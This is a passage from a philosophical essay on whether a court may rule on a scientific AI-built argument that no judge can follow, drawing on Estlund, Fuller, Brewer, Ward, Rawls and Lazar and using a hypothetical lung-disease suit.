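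Accuracy in such trials might still not carry over to diseases that a tissue test can't explain, because those may be more complex. Researchers could partly deal with this by sorting the cases by difficulty. Suppose a tribunal hears equal numbers of easy, middling and hard cases, and is right in 99%, 96% and 90% of them respectively. Its average is 95%, but nobody should expect it to be right in 95% of cases that are harder still. If it were right in 95% of each group, there would be more reason to expect the same accuracy in cases nobody can check, though this would still be a guess.

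### Whether a high probability is enough

Suppose this research went well, and the judge could say that her method is right in 97% of cases like Marsh's. Someone who thinks reliability is enough would have no further objection to the verdict. They would also have to approve of the medieval ordeal by hot iron, if the economist Peter Leeson is right that ordeals were accurate.

Many philosophers of law think a verdict needs more than a high probability of being right, at least in criminal cases. Ross (2022), in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, discusses a standard example in which ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which prisoner took no part. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but many people strongly resist convicting him on that basis. Some philosophers object that the court does not know he is guilty. Others object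 that its belief in his guilt is not sensitive to the truth, meaning that the court would have believed the same thing if he had been innocent.

As Ross reports, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher regard such requirements as a kind of fetishism. If courts demand more than a high probability of guilt, they will acquit more guilty people, some of whom will go on to assault or kill. Enoch and his colleagues ask how many extra victims their opponents would accept for verdicts to have the property those opponents require. The philosopher David Papineau similarly calls the preoccupation with legal knowledge a "stone-age hangover".

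Ross finds the question about extra victims forceful, but he replies that accuracy can be a fetish too. He imagines judges who hear cases in secret on a small island and use the written verdicts to mop up spilled cocktails. Hardly anyone would care if those verdicts were wrong. Mistakes matter mainly because of the harm they do, and some do far more harm than others. Ross suggests it would be worth fining two innocent people $20 each if the same change in procedure put one very dangerous criminal in prison. The same point applies to a tribunal that is right 95% of the time, because its mistakes could all harm patients or all harm manufacturers.

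Ross's own case for requiring more than a high probability of guilt starts from the philosopher Lara Buchak's observation that people blame someone only if they believe he did wrong. Someone who is 60% sure that a colleague stole from her does not blame him 60% as much as she would if she were certain. The state may quarantine a person who has a 50% chance of carrying a dangerous disease, because quarantine manages a risk without accusing anyone. A criminal conviction, by contrast, accuses someone on society's behalf. Ross concludes that a conviction is legitimate only if a reasonable member of society who considered the evidence could also judge the accused to be culpable. Papineau would rather change how people blame, so that they could also blame on statistical grounds. Ross doubts the change would be as small as Papineau suggests.

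Suppose prosecutors charged Ostrey's chief engineer over a tenant's death, and their only proof of causation was an argument like Marsh's. A citizen who worked through it would be as lost as the judge. She could rely on the method's track record, but she would know only that arguments of this kind are usually right, much as she might know that most of the prisoners in the yard were guilty.

The evidence against a prisoner in the yard, though, would be the same whether or not he joined the attack, whereas an argument built on factory records and tissue samples might have failed if the coating had been harmless. If so, the verdict would be sensitive to the truth even though neither judge nor citizen could see why. Whether the argument would have failed again depends on whether a false case is harder to defend than a true one, which is an empirical question.

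Ross limits his argument to criminal law. A judge in a civil case can properly find for a claimant when she is only 51% confident, which is too little for outright belief. Marsh's award is therefore easier to defend on grounds of reliability than the engineer's conviction would be.

But verdicts that are sensitive to the truth also encourage people to obey the law, and this practical benefit applies to civil courts too. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher themselves defended sensitivity on this ground in a 2012 paper. A prisoner who expects the court to convict him on the 99% figure whatever he does has no legal incentive to stay out of the attack. Similarly, if verdicts depended mainly on whose advocate could keep answering, Ostrey would gain more from buying a better advocate than from testing its next coating.

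## Estlund's combined view, and why knowing best does not give authority

Estlund developed epistemic proceduralism to explain why citizens should obey democratic laws. It requires a procedure to be accurate as well as fair. Because he used the jury trial as his model, the view is easy to apply to courts.

### Why neither fairness nor correctness is enough

Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, argues that if fairness were all that mattered, people who disagreed about two options could toss a coin, since no method is fairer. He assumes that hardly anyone would feel bound by a political decision made this way. So fairness can't be the only reason elections and trials are binding.

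Estlund uses a "post-deliberative coin flip" to test the idea that a trial is fair in a richer sense because the parties get to argue. Everyone argues for as long as they like, and then a coin picks one of the options that still has support. Marsh's judge would read the 4,200 steps and the three hundred objections, and then toss a coin. Ostrey would have been heard, but nothing it said could have affected the result. A defender of fairness may reply that hearings matter because a good tribunal recognises the better arguments. Estlund agrees, but "better" then means better by some standard outside the procedure, so the defender now cares about right answers.

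The opposite extreme is the view that a verdict binds only if it is correct, which Estlund calls a correctness theory. He finds it in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that a citizen on the losing side of a properly conducted vote should conclude that he was wrong. On this theory, the loser's only reason to obey is that the verdict is correct, which the loser denies.

A correctness theorist can add that the court is almost always right, so the losing party should change its mind. Estlund doubts that this works for moral questions. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards with a moral statement on each, 999 of them true. Someone with no firm opinion on physician-assisted suicide draws a card stating that it is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks she could consistently grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still decline to adopt it as her own judgment.

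He adds that the same attitude apparently makes no sense for factual judgments, and Marsh's case depended on a fact. If the cards were about lung disease, a person who drew "the coating caused it" and stayed undecided would be ignoring good evidence. So if the judge's method had a record like that, Ostrey's directors ought to change their minds about the coating. But Estlund asks the loser only to obey, and leaves it free to go on thinking the court was wrong.

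Estlund himself proposes a procedure that is impartial between the parties, does better than chance, and is the most accurate of those that all qualified people could accept. The procedure need not be very accurate. He imagines that the tax laws charge him more than is just. He is right that other citizens answered his objections badly, but he still owes the tax. If Ostrey's engineers have really found the flaw in step 2,907, they are in the same position, provided that courts like Marsh's meet Estlund's conditions.

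### The jury, and a consent nobody may refuse

Estlund argues that a jailer must keep a convicted prisoner locked up even if the jailer thinks the jury was wrong. He traces this duty partly to the features of a trial that help uncover the truth, such as testimony, cross-examination, equality between the adversaries and discussion among the jurors. If juries decided at random, he says, it would be hard to see why jailers should give their verdicts much weight.

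This explains why a court has to be reasonably accurate, but not why its accuracy should bind people who never agreed to obey it. John Locke held that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund objects that they could then consent without noticing, when the point of requiring consent is to let them choose. He suggests instead that a refusal sometimes doesn't count. Suppose a man asks a friend to help clean his garage under his direction, and the friend owes him so much help that it would be wrong to say no. Estlund thinks refusing does not free the friend from the duty. On this view, which he calls normative consent, someone is under an authority if it would be wrong to refuse to consent to it.

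For courts, Estlund imagines a society called Prejuria, described in Trejo-Mathys's *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*. Its people agree on what is forbidden and how to punish it, but they have no courts. Private punishers act on biased guesses, and several may punish the same person for the same offence. If some citizens set up a workable jury system, it would be wrong for the others to refuse its authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) says the case depends crucially on the jury system having decent accuracy "in a way that can be agreed by all qualified points of view."

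Normative consent creates a duty but no right to use force, so the man may not drag his friend into the garage. If the argument works for Marsh's court, it explains why Ostrey should not hide its money abroad. Whether officers may seize the money depends on whether qualified people could accept the court's procedure.

Ostrey can reply that Prejuria had no courts, and that the argument depends heavily on this. It would be wrong to refuse the only available court, but less obviously wrong to refuse a court that decides by whose advocate keeps answering when ordinary courts exist. People in Marsh's position could answer that ordinary courts are little use to them if every claim too complex for the judge must fail.

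### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund most wants to block an old argument against democracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument that political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that an elite knows them better than others do. Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive and attacks the step from knowing to ruling. He calls this step the expert/boss fallacy and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

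Estlund points out that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, and that most people have never consented to their government. So the fact that patients follow doctors' orders doesn't show that knowing best gives authority. In 2006 he wrote on Cato Unbound, an online forum, that there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" doesn't make anyone one of them.

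Estlund argues that knowing best does not give authority, because other people may not be able to recognise who knows best. Even if the Pope really did know God's will, he thinks, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, though the atheists would be mistaken. A justification for coercion has to be acceptable to all qualified points of view, and a point of view can be qualified without being true. Not every point of view is qualified, however, and objections that depend on the objector being crazy or vicious, or believing that their race has a right to rule, carry no moral weight.

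Estlund argued in Cato Unbound that the economist Bryan Caplan's case for economists knowing best does not justify giving them extra votes. Whether Estlund himself doubts the economists does not matter, because some reasonable citizens could. Trejo-Mathys explains how Estlund applies the point to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes. Even if education improves judgment, educated people may have other biases that nobody has identified or could test for, and these might do more harm than the education does good. Estlund's objection requires only that this suspicion be reasonable.

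### Whether the judge made the advocate boss

Marsh's advocate offered an argument but never claimed a right to give orders. A lawfully appointed judge gave the order. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, meaning roughly that people may have good reason to rely on it in forming beliefs. A system could have that kind of authority without any right to give orders.

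But an official can let someone else make a decision while keeping the office. If a king signs whatever his astrologer puts in front of him, the astrologer governs the country even though he commands no one. An adviser remains an adviser as long as the official can recognize bad advice and reject it for that reason. Judges can usually do this with lawyers' arguments, but Marsh's judge could not do it with the 4,200 steps.

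She could still have rejected the argument if an objection had gone unanswered, so she was letting the contest between the advocates decide rather than deferring to one of them. She was more like a king who hires two rival astrologers and follows whichever one silences the other.

She also avoided the plain form of the expert/boss fallacy, which would have been to reason that the advocate knew best and that its conclusion therefore bound Ostrey. She reasoned instead that her office allowed her to decide and that the contest was the best evidence she had. Ostrey can still ask who made the contest the court's way of deciding.

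Cerovac (2021), in *Re-Reading Estlund*, responds to the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, who argues that views like Estlund's leave experts too little room because they allow nobody a privileged say. The complaint has force, because popular opinion that ignores expertise can produce bad laws on vaccination or climate change. Cerovac replies that Estlund requires equality when citizens authorise decision-makers, but not when the decision-makers do their work. Members of parliament have far more influence over laws than other people do, and this is acceptable because everyone had an equal vote in choosing them. Experts can have special power on the same terms, and that power comes from the authorisation rather than their expertise.

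So an elected legislature could pass a statute telling courts to rely on contests between AI advocates when the judge cannot understand a case, perhaps only with systems that had passed certain tests. A judge who followed it could cite the statute as the authority for her method. The statute could not make a method legitimate if it did no better than chance, just as it could not legitimise settling small claims by coin toss. But Marsh's judge had no such statute. The law authorised her to weigh evidence, and she adopted the contest on her own initiative.

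### Whose doubts count

Followers of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas object that Estlund concedes too much to experts at the start. According to Trejo-Mathys, a Habermasian would deny that some people know better than others what is just, because everyone affected has an equal part in working that out together. Estlund accuses Habermas of leaving no standard for judging the results of a political procedure. Trejo-Mathys thinks this misreads Habermas, who holds that law is legitimate only if it does not contradict basic moral principles.

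Some people plainly know more than others about lungs and particles, so denying that there are experts would not help Ostrey much. Trejo-Mathys himself says that a society knows nuclear physics through its physicists, and that everyone else, if asked about it, would refer the question to them. Estlund's reply to would-be rulers doesn't depend on denying that they know best, so it applies to factual experts too.

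Trejo-Mathys reports another point of Habermas's, that a discussion supports a presumption in favour of its result only if the people in it are really exchanging reasons. He imagines reciting a poem to someone who murmurs "yes" when asked if she liked it, but who turns out to have been dreaming. Marsh's judge may likewise have accepted the argument on causation without responding to its reasons. Ostrey could say that the parties' advocates had a discussion and the court only watched.

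Trejo-Mathys also asks who decides which points of view are qualified. He recalls a reviewer who responded to Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's votes by saying that people would soon be demanding votes for their dogs. The reviewer treated her view as unworthy of an answer, and it took a long political struggle to change that. Courts could dismiss people who distrust AI advocates in the same way if they were free to class that distrust as irrational.

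Other critics question the requirement itself. Estlund's *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) notes that David Copp calls one of its key features a "stipulation" and that Gerald Gaus calls the argument for it "very modest". Estlund's main defence is that everyone has to draw a line somewhere, because a rule that counted every point of view would let Nazis veto any justification. That is a good reason to have a line, but it doesn't settle where the line goes in a hard case. A court could sensibly ask whether someone could hold the doubt before knowing which side she would be on. A worry about how AI advocates behave when nobody can check them passes this test, but Ostrey's certainty that this verdict is wrong fails it, since Ostrey has two million at stake.

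### Reliable, but opaque at the decisive step

Suppose the judge's method gave the right answer in 97% of the hidden-answer tests. Estlund's theory would not rule out the method just because nobody can see how it works. Estlund imagines consulting a panel of medical experts who discuss his treatment and then vote. One majority may favour drug X, another may say that anyone on X should also take drug Y, and a third may vote against Y. He would not mind the inconsistency if he had independent reason to think that this was the best way to find the right treatment, because he wants the right treatment and does not need a coherent opinion from the panel.

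Qualified people have to be able to recognise that the method is accurate. In an ordinary trial they can partly see why it is, since anyone can understand how cross-examination catches a liar. With the contest of advocates they would have only the test results. But anyone can count right answers, and a person who dismissed a long, public and honest record for no reason would seem much like someone who refused to believe that aspirin relieves pain.

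A qualified person could still have reasons for doubt. The tests covered only checkable cases, and Marsh's was not checkable. The two advocates might also share a blind spot. Suppose developers trained both on medical literature that understates the risks of a certain coating. Neither would raise the problem, and the tests would miss it if the researchers had taken their answers from the same literature. Like the worry about educated voters, this is a suspicion of a bias that nobody has identified. On Estlund's view, such a doubt defeats the justification even if it is false.

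*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to rule by those who know best do not apply to rule by AI. This is partly right about courts. Giving economists extra votes ranks some citizens above others, but relying on a machine because it is better at tracing particles does not. The worry about hidden bias still applies. The paper instead objects that rule by AI would not give people enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. That objection seems stronger against an AI government than against a finding about what scarred someone's lungs.

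A larger tribunal would not necessarily remove the doubts. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority is more reliable than its members if each is more often right than wrong and they judge independently. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time if each judge were right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each were right 40% of the time. Estlund declines to rest his theory on the theorem, partly because people whose views are systematically bad can easily do worse than a coin. Cerovac reports that Estlund thinks tossing a coin would have produced better laws on race in Nazi Germany than voting did. Judges who all heard the same persuasive, uncheckable argument could likewise go wrong together.

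So if qualified people can doubt the 97% figure, but nobody reasonable doubts that judges who accept only what they can follow are right 80% of the time, Estlund's theory favours those judges. He accepts that some procedures may be more accurate than those everyone can accept. As a result, more people might wrongly lose because of other people's reasonable but false suspicions.

But the familiar procedure has to be acceptable too. A rule that a claimant loses whenever the judge cannot follow her argument favours companies that cause complicated injuries over the people who suffer them. Someone could object to that rule before knowing whether she would ever be ill. If qualified people can reject both procedures, then on Estlund's view a court would have to look for a third. Perhaps an independent body could test the advocates in public, and the judge could find for a claimant on an argument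 she can't follow only when a laboratory result also supports it.

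## The view that the tribunal must understand the reasons it acts on

Many lawyers would say that a judge who cannot follow a claimant's argument must find against her, because judging means weighing the parties' arguments and nobody can weigh an argument she doesn't understand. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, offers a basis for this view by comparing ways of settling things according to how the people affected take part. Citizens take part in an election by voting, traders in a contract by bargaining, and litigants in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone whose office obliges them to listen. A judge who sleeps through counsel's speech fails in that duty, while a voter who sleeps through a party broadcast does nothing very wrong. A judge at a livestock show must also be impartial, but need not let the owners argue their case.

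Fuller infers that courts bear a burden of rationality that markets and elections do not. A farmer who swaps potatoes for onions can defend the trade by saying that it suited both farmers. A majority can prevail because it is the majority. A judge has to defend her decision on general grounds, because litigants can take part only by arguing. If the decision makes no pretence to rationality, their participation is pointless and the proceeding, in Fuller's phrase, "becomes a farce".

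Marsh's judge did give a general ground for her verdict, which was that Ostrey's advocate had run out of answers. But she would have reached the same verdict if a clerk had replaced every technical term in the three hundred exchanges with a nonsense word, because she would still have seen which objections got a reply. In Fuller's account, litigants address the person who decides, and Ostrey never really managed to do that.

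Fuller accepts that some disputes don't suit courts. His test is whether the parties' proofs and arguments could still be meaningful. For example, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. The right home for each painting depended on where the others went, so neither museum's lawyer would have had a clear issue to argue. Fuller would leave such tasks to managers or to bargaining. Marsh's suit does have a clear issue, but it may fail his test for a different reason. A legislature that thought it failed could take such claims out of the courts, for instance by taxing manufacturers to fund compensation for sick tenants without deciding which coating harmed whom.

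### Choosing between experts by the wrong signs

Fuller's judge goes wrong by not listening. In the late 1990s, the American legal philosopher Scott Brewer wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* about judges and jurors who do listen but, as Cheng complains, must choose between scientists whose field they do not know. Judges have long admitted this problem. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* reprints Learned Hand's 1901 account of it, in which he asked how jurors could judge between statements based on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". It also reprints a 1995 opinion in the *Daubert* litigation, in which a federal appeal court described itself as "certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

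Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, reconstructs Brewer's argument, which starts from a norm that Brewer calls intellectual due process. Under this norm, a court must not find facts in an epistemically arbitrary way. A verdict by coin toss breaks the norm even when the right side wins, because the verdict is correct only by luck. Brewer thinks a scientific finding also breaks it when the court had no competent way to reach that finding.

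He then considers how a non-expert might choose between two experts. She could second-guess the science herself, but she lacks the training. She could look for plain failures of reasoning, such as self-contradiction, but laypeople can spot only a small share of an expert's mistakes. She could go by the witness's manner, but there is no reason to think that persuasive people are more often right. Or she could compare credentials. She would then need to trust some group of experts to know which credentials matter, and another group to know which experts to trust. Dillon thinks courts can tolerate that regress, since everyone has a rough idea of what a university post is worth. A worse problem is that the rivals' credentials often match. Brewer concludes that when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials disagree, a non-expert will on average do no better than by tossing a coin.

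This argument combines a claim about what courts owe people with a claim about how well non-experts choose. If laypeople could recognize some reliable sign of the truth, a judge who relied on it would not be deciding arbitrarily, even if she didn't understand the science. So Brewer's premises support a demand for understanding only if judges have no other non-arbitrary way to decide. Goldman lists experts' past record among a novice's sources of evidence, but it isn't among the four methods in Dillon's account.

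Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, accepts the norm but disputes the scepticism. He agrees that no criterion, or set of criteria, will settle every conflict between experts, but thinks we shouldn't look for one, because testimony is reliable in different ways in different fields and at different times. On this approach, a judge might reasonably rely on test results for one kind of witness and on independent agreement for another. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that such criteria are almost always unhelpful when people are "genuinely at a loss who to trust". Marsh's judge was in that position, since she had two advocates with no known difference in quality and no record of how either behaved when nobody could check.

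### Putting the expert inside the court

Brewer proposes giving legal authority and scientific competence to the same person, who would wear "two hats". He suggests science courts, magistrates with scientific training, or agencies staffed by scientists. Dillon replies that a generalist judge would need expertise in every science that comes up in court, and that few people are qualified in both law and even one of the relevant sciences.

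Dillon blames the difficulty on the assumption that only individual people can know things. On a large ship, several crew members take bearings on different landmarks and report them to a plotter, who works out the position. No one has all the information, yet the crew as a whole knows where the ship is. Dillon wants courts to know science in the same way. He proposes an office of scientists within the US federal courts, called scientific adjuncts, at least one of whom would join every case involving their field. They would decide whether expert evidence was reliable enough to admit, and the judge could overrule them only for clear error. At trial they would give the jury their own opinion of the parties' experts, and they could set aside a verdict that contradicted the science.

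This improves on asking one untrained person to choose, and it might rescue some cases like Marsh's. If specialists could follow her argument a piece at a time, the court could give 42 of them a hundred steps each. No one would understand the whole argument, but every step would have someone who understood it. However, small errors add up. If each specialist had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving their hundred steps, the chance that all 42 approvals were right would be about 66% (0.99 to the power of 42). Somebody would also have to check that the pieces fitted together.

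Dillon's plan doesn't help with an argument that no human specialist can follow. If a court appointed an AI system as its adjunct, one might say that the court, as an institution, understood the argument, but neither the judge nor Ostrey would understand it any better than before. Ostrey would have a third AI system to trust, though at least neither party would have hired this one.

### How far a judge may rely on what she cannot work out

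Courts and laboratories have to take some things on trust. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, discusses the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out that some results in physics and mathematics are so complex that no one researcher knows all the reasons for them. Hardwig concluded that rational people must sometimes accept what experts tell them passively and uncritically. Ward avoids this conclusion by distinguishing strong from weak epistemic authority. A listener gives an expert strong authority if she adopts the expert's belief, with the same degree of confidence, instead of thinking for herself. She gives weak authority if she treats the expert's opinion as evidence and gives it as much weight as she has reason to think such opinions deserve. Ward thinks only weak authority belongs in court.

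Ward's main opponent is Linda Zagzebski, who adapts Raz's account of authority to beliefs. Roughly, she holds that someone should believe what an authority believes if she would reach the truth more often that way than by working things out herself. Ward replies that an expert can be more reliable than a layperson and still not be reliable enough. Suppose a disease has five possible causes, and a layperson picks the right one 20% of the time while an expert picks it 40% of the time. The cause the expert names is still probably wrong. Because actions are usually all or nothing, it can make sense to obey whoever is right more often, but beliefs come in degrees, so a judge can be 40% confident in the expert's answer.

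Ward uses the English case of *R v Dallagher* to illustrate the effects of strong authority. A witness who claimed expertise in ear prints told a murder jury that he was "absolutely convinced" that Dallagher's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure the witness was right. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, but prosecutors dropped the charges after the DNA in the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's. Ward cannot see what evidence could have made the jury sure that the expert's confidence was justified.

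He prefers the approach of the Scottish case *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*. Davie said that blasting for a sewer had cracked his bungalow. The defendants' engineer applied a published formula and testified that the house was too far away for the blasting to have damaged it. No expert contradicted him, but the judge found for Davie because the cracks had appeared when the blasting took place. On appeal, Lord Cooper rejected the argument that the judge had to accept the engineer's opinion. He said that expert evidence counts if it is "intelligible, convincing and tested", and that the parties had not come to court for "an oracular pronouncement".

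The judge in *Davie* could not have derived the formula, and Ward says this is why he was justified in relying on an expert for it. But he could understand the evidence for it. Apparently only one relevant experiment existed, and he thought the building in it was probably sturdier than Davie's bungalow. So he had a reason to doubt that the formula applied, and he could have explained that reason to anyone.

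This suggests a defensible demand for understanding. A tribunal need not follow every step of an expert's reasoning, but it must understand why the evidence it relies on supports its finding. Marsh's judge knew that Ostrey's advocate had fallen silent, but did not understand why its silence should mean that the coating was harmful. Her claim that causation was "more likely than not" has the form of weak authority, because it comes in degrees, but she had no evidence for the degree of likelihood she claimed.

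A stricter position is that courts should not defer to experts at all. *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* points out that some cases take months to explain to a jury even though they have nothing to do with science, and that the law still makes the parties teach the jurors what they need to know. The paper questions why the law should settle for deference when the subject is technical. According to the paper, cases where this kind of teaching would fail are hard to find. An AI system that argued at a level beyond any human expert would produce them regularly, and a court that refused all deference would then have to reject every claim that depended on such an argument.

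Ward's position also differs from the view that reliable outcomes are enough. Suppose that contests between AI advocates pick the right side 97% of the time, but nobody has tested this. Someone who cares only about reliability can say that Marsh's judge used a good method without knowing it. Ward holds that a verdict has to rest on reasons that the tribunal itself can reach and justify publicly, so on his view the judge was merely lucky. Ward's answer seems better for courts, because a judge who couldn't tell a 97% reliable method from a 50% reliable one would have used either with equal confidence.

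### What the judge owes the person she decides about

All of this treats understanding as a way to avoid mistakes. But a judge who fails to understand might also wrong a party even if the verdict is correct. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) ask why it should matter that a lender or a parole board relies on an opaque automated system. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that relying on such systems sometimes breaches these duties. The duties are partly epistemic, so they govern how the decision-maker forms her beliefs as well as what she does.

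If that is right, Ostrey has a complaint even when the coating is in fact deadly. The company offered three hundred considerations, and the judge weighed none of them as a point about particles or lungs. A person would have a stronger complaint than a company. A prisoner whose parole depends on a judgment about his character has more reason to mind that nobody thought about him than Ostrey's shareholders have to mind that nobody thought about their coating.

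But the judge owes Marsh the same consideration. If she throws out the 4,200 steps unread because she can't follow them, she has considered Marsh's case no more than she considered Ostrey's objections. Grant and colleagues call a breach of this duty a weighty consideration against opaque systems, which is weaker than a prohibition. Since the judge cannot fully perform the duty toward either side, it doesn't settle who should win, and she needs a rule to decide that.

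### The rule that the proponent loses

The obvious rule is that an argument the tribunal cannot follow has not discharged the burden of persuasion, so the party who needed it loses. This follows from ordinary principles. Ward says that in a civil trial a judge should not believe what a party has to prove unless she is satisfied that the evidence makes it more probable than not. Only reasons available to her can satisfy her, and an argument she can neither follow nor test gives her none. So if Marsh's other evidence falls short, Marsh loses. Fuller's remarks about rights give some further support. Someone who begs or threatens need not justify himself, but someone who says "I have a right to it" implies that there is a standard by which others can test the claim.

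The weak step is giving the argument no weight, because the way the contest went might be indirect evidence of causation. Suppose that from the evidence the judge can follow, such as Marsh's years in the flat and her doctors' testimony, the judge puts the chance that the coating caused the disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, she should multiply those odds by how often an advocate in Ostrey's position runs out of answers when the claim is true, divided by how often that happens when the claim is false.

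| Runs out when the claim is true | Runs out when it is false | Ratio | Chance that the coating did it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 71% |

If Brewer's coin-toss conclusion holds for advocates as well as experts, the ratio is 1 and the contest gives the judge no evidence either way. She needed a ratio above 4 to find for Marsh, and she had no evidence of what the ratio was. So Marsh should have lost because nobody had measured how informative such contests are, not because the argument was hard.

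The rule therefore has a strict form and a modest form. Under the strict form, an argument that the tribunal can neither follow nor test counts for nothing, no matter what is known about the method behind it. Under the modest form, it counts for as much as the evidence about the method supports. If hidden-answer trials had shown a ratio of 10, only the modest rule would allow a verdict for Marsh. The modest rule fits Ward's view better, since he accepts that a fingerprint examiner's good results in tests can be evidence of her skill. It also lets Ostrey make arguments that the judge can follow, such as that the test cases were simpler than this one, much as the judge in *Davie* thought that the experimenters' building was sturdier than the bungalow.

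### When the argument was true

Suppose that all 4,200 steps are sound and the coating did scar Marsh's lungs, but nobody has tested the contest. She gets nothing under either version of the rule. A defender can say that the court found only that she had not proved her case, not that the coating was harmless, and that no officer took anything from anyone. This may comfort a judge somewhat, but it does little for Marsh, who cannot sue again. Intellectual due process may also support her objection. Beecher-Monas, an American law professor, argues that many judges deprive litigants of it by ignoring the science, both when they exclude sound evidence and when they admit baseless evidence. Rejecting a sound argument because it is unfamiliar may be as arbitrary as accepting a bad one because it is fluent.

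A better defence is that the rule would change how advocates behave. An AI system that can build a 4,200-step argument can probably also find something that the argument predicts and a laboratory could check, and it would have reason to look if its client would otherwise lose. Even if Marsh's advocate had found only the tissue test, the judge would have had some evidence she could use. The rule would then mostly disadvantage people whose claims have no consequences that anyone can afford to test. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, reminds philosophers that the law of evidence also has to serve the organisation of trials, good government and enforcement. Those aims give some support to a default rule that is sometimes unjust but lets everyone know in advance what they must produce.

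The same pressure would also reward advocates for making false arguments look simple. A judge may already think she understands an argument when she doesn't, and Dillon warns that training judges in science can make this worse by giving them a false sense of competence. If Marsh's honest advocate submits all 4,200 steps and a dishonest one submits ten readable pages, a strict judge will reject the true argument and may accept the false one.

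The strict rule can also harm an innocent defendant. Suppose Marsh's ordinary evidence puts the chance that Ostrey caused the disease at 60%, and Ostrey answers with a correct argument, which nobody can follow, that an inherited condition caused it. The strict rule gives that argument no weight, so Ostrey pays two million for an illness it did not cause. The burden of proof cannot justify this, since Ostrey did not have to prove anything. The modest rule would at least let Ostrey show that contests of this kind are informative, and because the odds against it are only 3 to 2, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its favour would be enough.

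The strict rule is hardest to defend in a criminal court. Suppose jurors in the case of the tenant's death can follow the evidence against Ostrey's chief engineer, but cannot follow her AI advocate's sound proof that the particles could not have killed him. She needs only a reasonable doubt. If tests had shown that such defences are right 30% of the time, that rate would be far too low to win a civil claim, but the jurors could not ignore it before sending someone to prison. Without such tests, they would have to decide whether an argument they cannot understand should count as a doubt. Always counting it would let anyone with a capable enough advocate escape conviction by being obscure, while never counting it would mean convicting the engineer despite a sound proof of her innocence.

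## The view that citizens must be able to follow the justification

If Marsh's judge could follow all 4,200 steps, Ostrey could no longer complain that she had not understood its objections. But the officers who collect the two million act in the name of the whole country, and nearly everyone in it would know only that a very clever judge had been convinced. Many political philosophers think this is not enough, because people should be able to see why the state uses force in their name.

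### Why Rawls looked to a supreme court

Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the fact that citizens of a free country will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, yet must share one set of laws. He therefore wants them to justify at least the basic terms of their political life by public reason, meaning considerations that other reasonable citizens can accept. His principle of legitimacy says that citizens should be able to endorse the essentials of the constitution in the light of "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason". Brinkmann reads him as also requiring that this acceptability be common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone can accept the reasons, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

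Rawls called a supreme court the exemplar of public reason because it is the only branch of government that must use public reason alone. A supreme court judge has to write an opinion based on the constitution, the statutes and the precedents, and may not cite her faith, whereas a member of parliament voting on an ordinary spending bill may follow her religion or her tastes. Rawls suggested that citizens test their own political arguments by imagining them as a supreme court opinion and asking whether they would look reasonable or outrageous.

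This comparison works only if people can read a court's opinion and judge it. Rawls therefore held that citizens engaged in public reason may rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, but not on elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. Marsh's argument would not qualify, since no scientist has been able to follow it or agree with it.

But Rawls made these demands for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and a claim for damages involves neither. Ordinary courts routinely decide between disputing scientists. His theory gives a strong reason why a constitutional court should not use an argument nobody can follow to decide who may vote, but a much weaker reason against what Marsh's judge did.

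### Power that the public cannot check

The philosopher Seth Lazar's argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* applies to ordinary courts because it starts from power of any kind. By power he means that one person can shape another's prospects, options or attitudes and the other cannot do the same in return. Marsh's judge had this power over Ostrey. Lazar thinks such power threatens freedom and equality even when it is used well, so good results rarely justify it by themselves. Those who hold power must also follow public rules and answer for their mistakes, which he calls legitimacy, and the community must have authorised them, which he calls authority. Both are conditions of what this report has so far called legitimacy.

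He then asks the reader to imagine a state that does good things but whose citizens cannot find out whether its officials keep to the rules or who authorised them. He thinks it almost true by definition that such a state fails both conditions. Citizens cannot hold officials to rules if they cannot tell when officials break them, and authorising a person to act unseen is like consenting without knowing to what. So he adds a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to determine that its holders are using it properly.

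Lazar illustrates this with a town that secretly chooses a thousand special litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter that someone else dropped. She was chosen, but neither of you can show it, and he doubts that she has given you any reason to obey.

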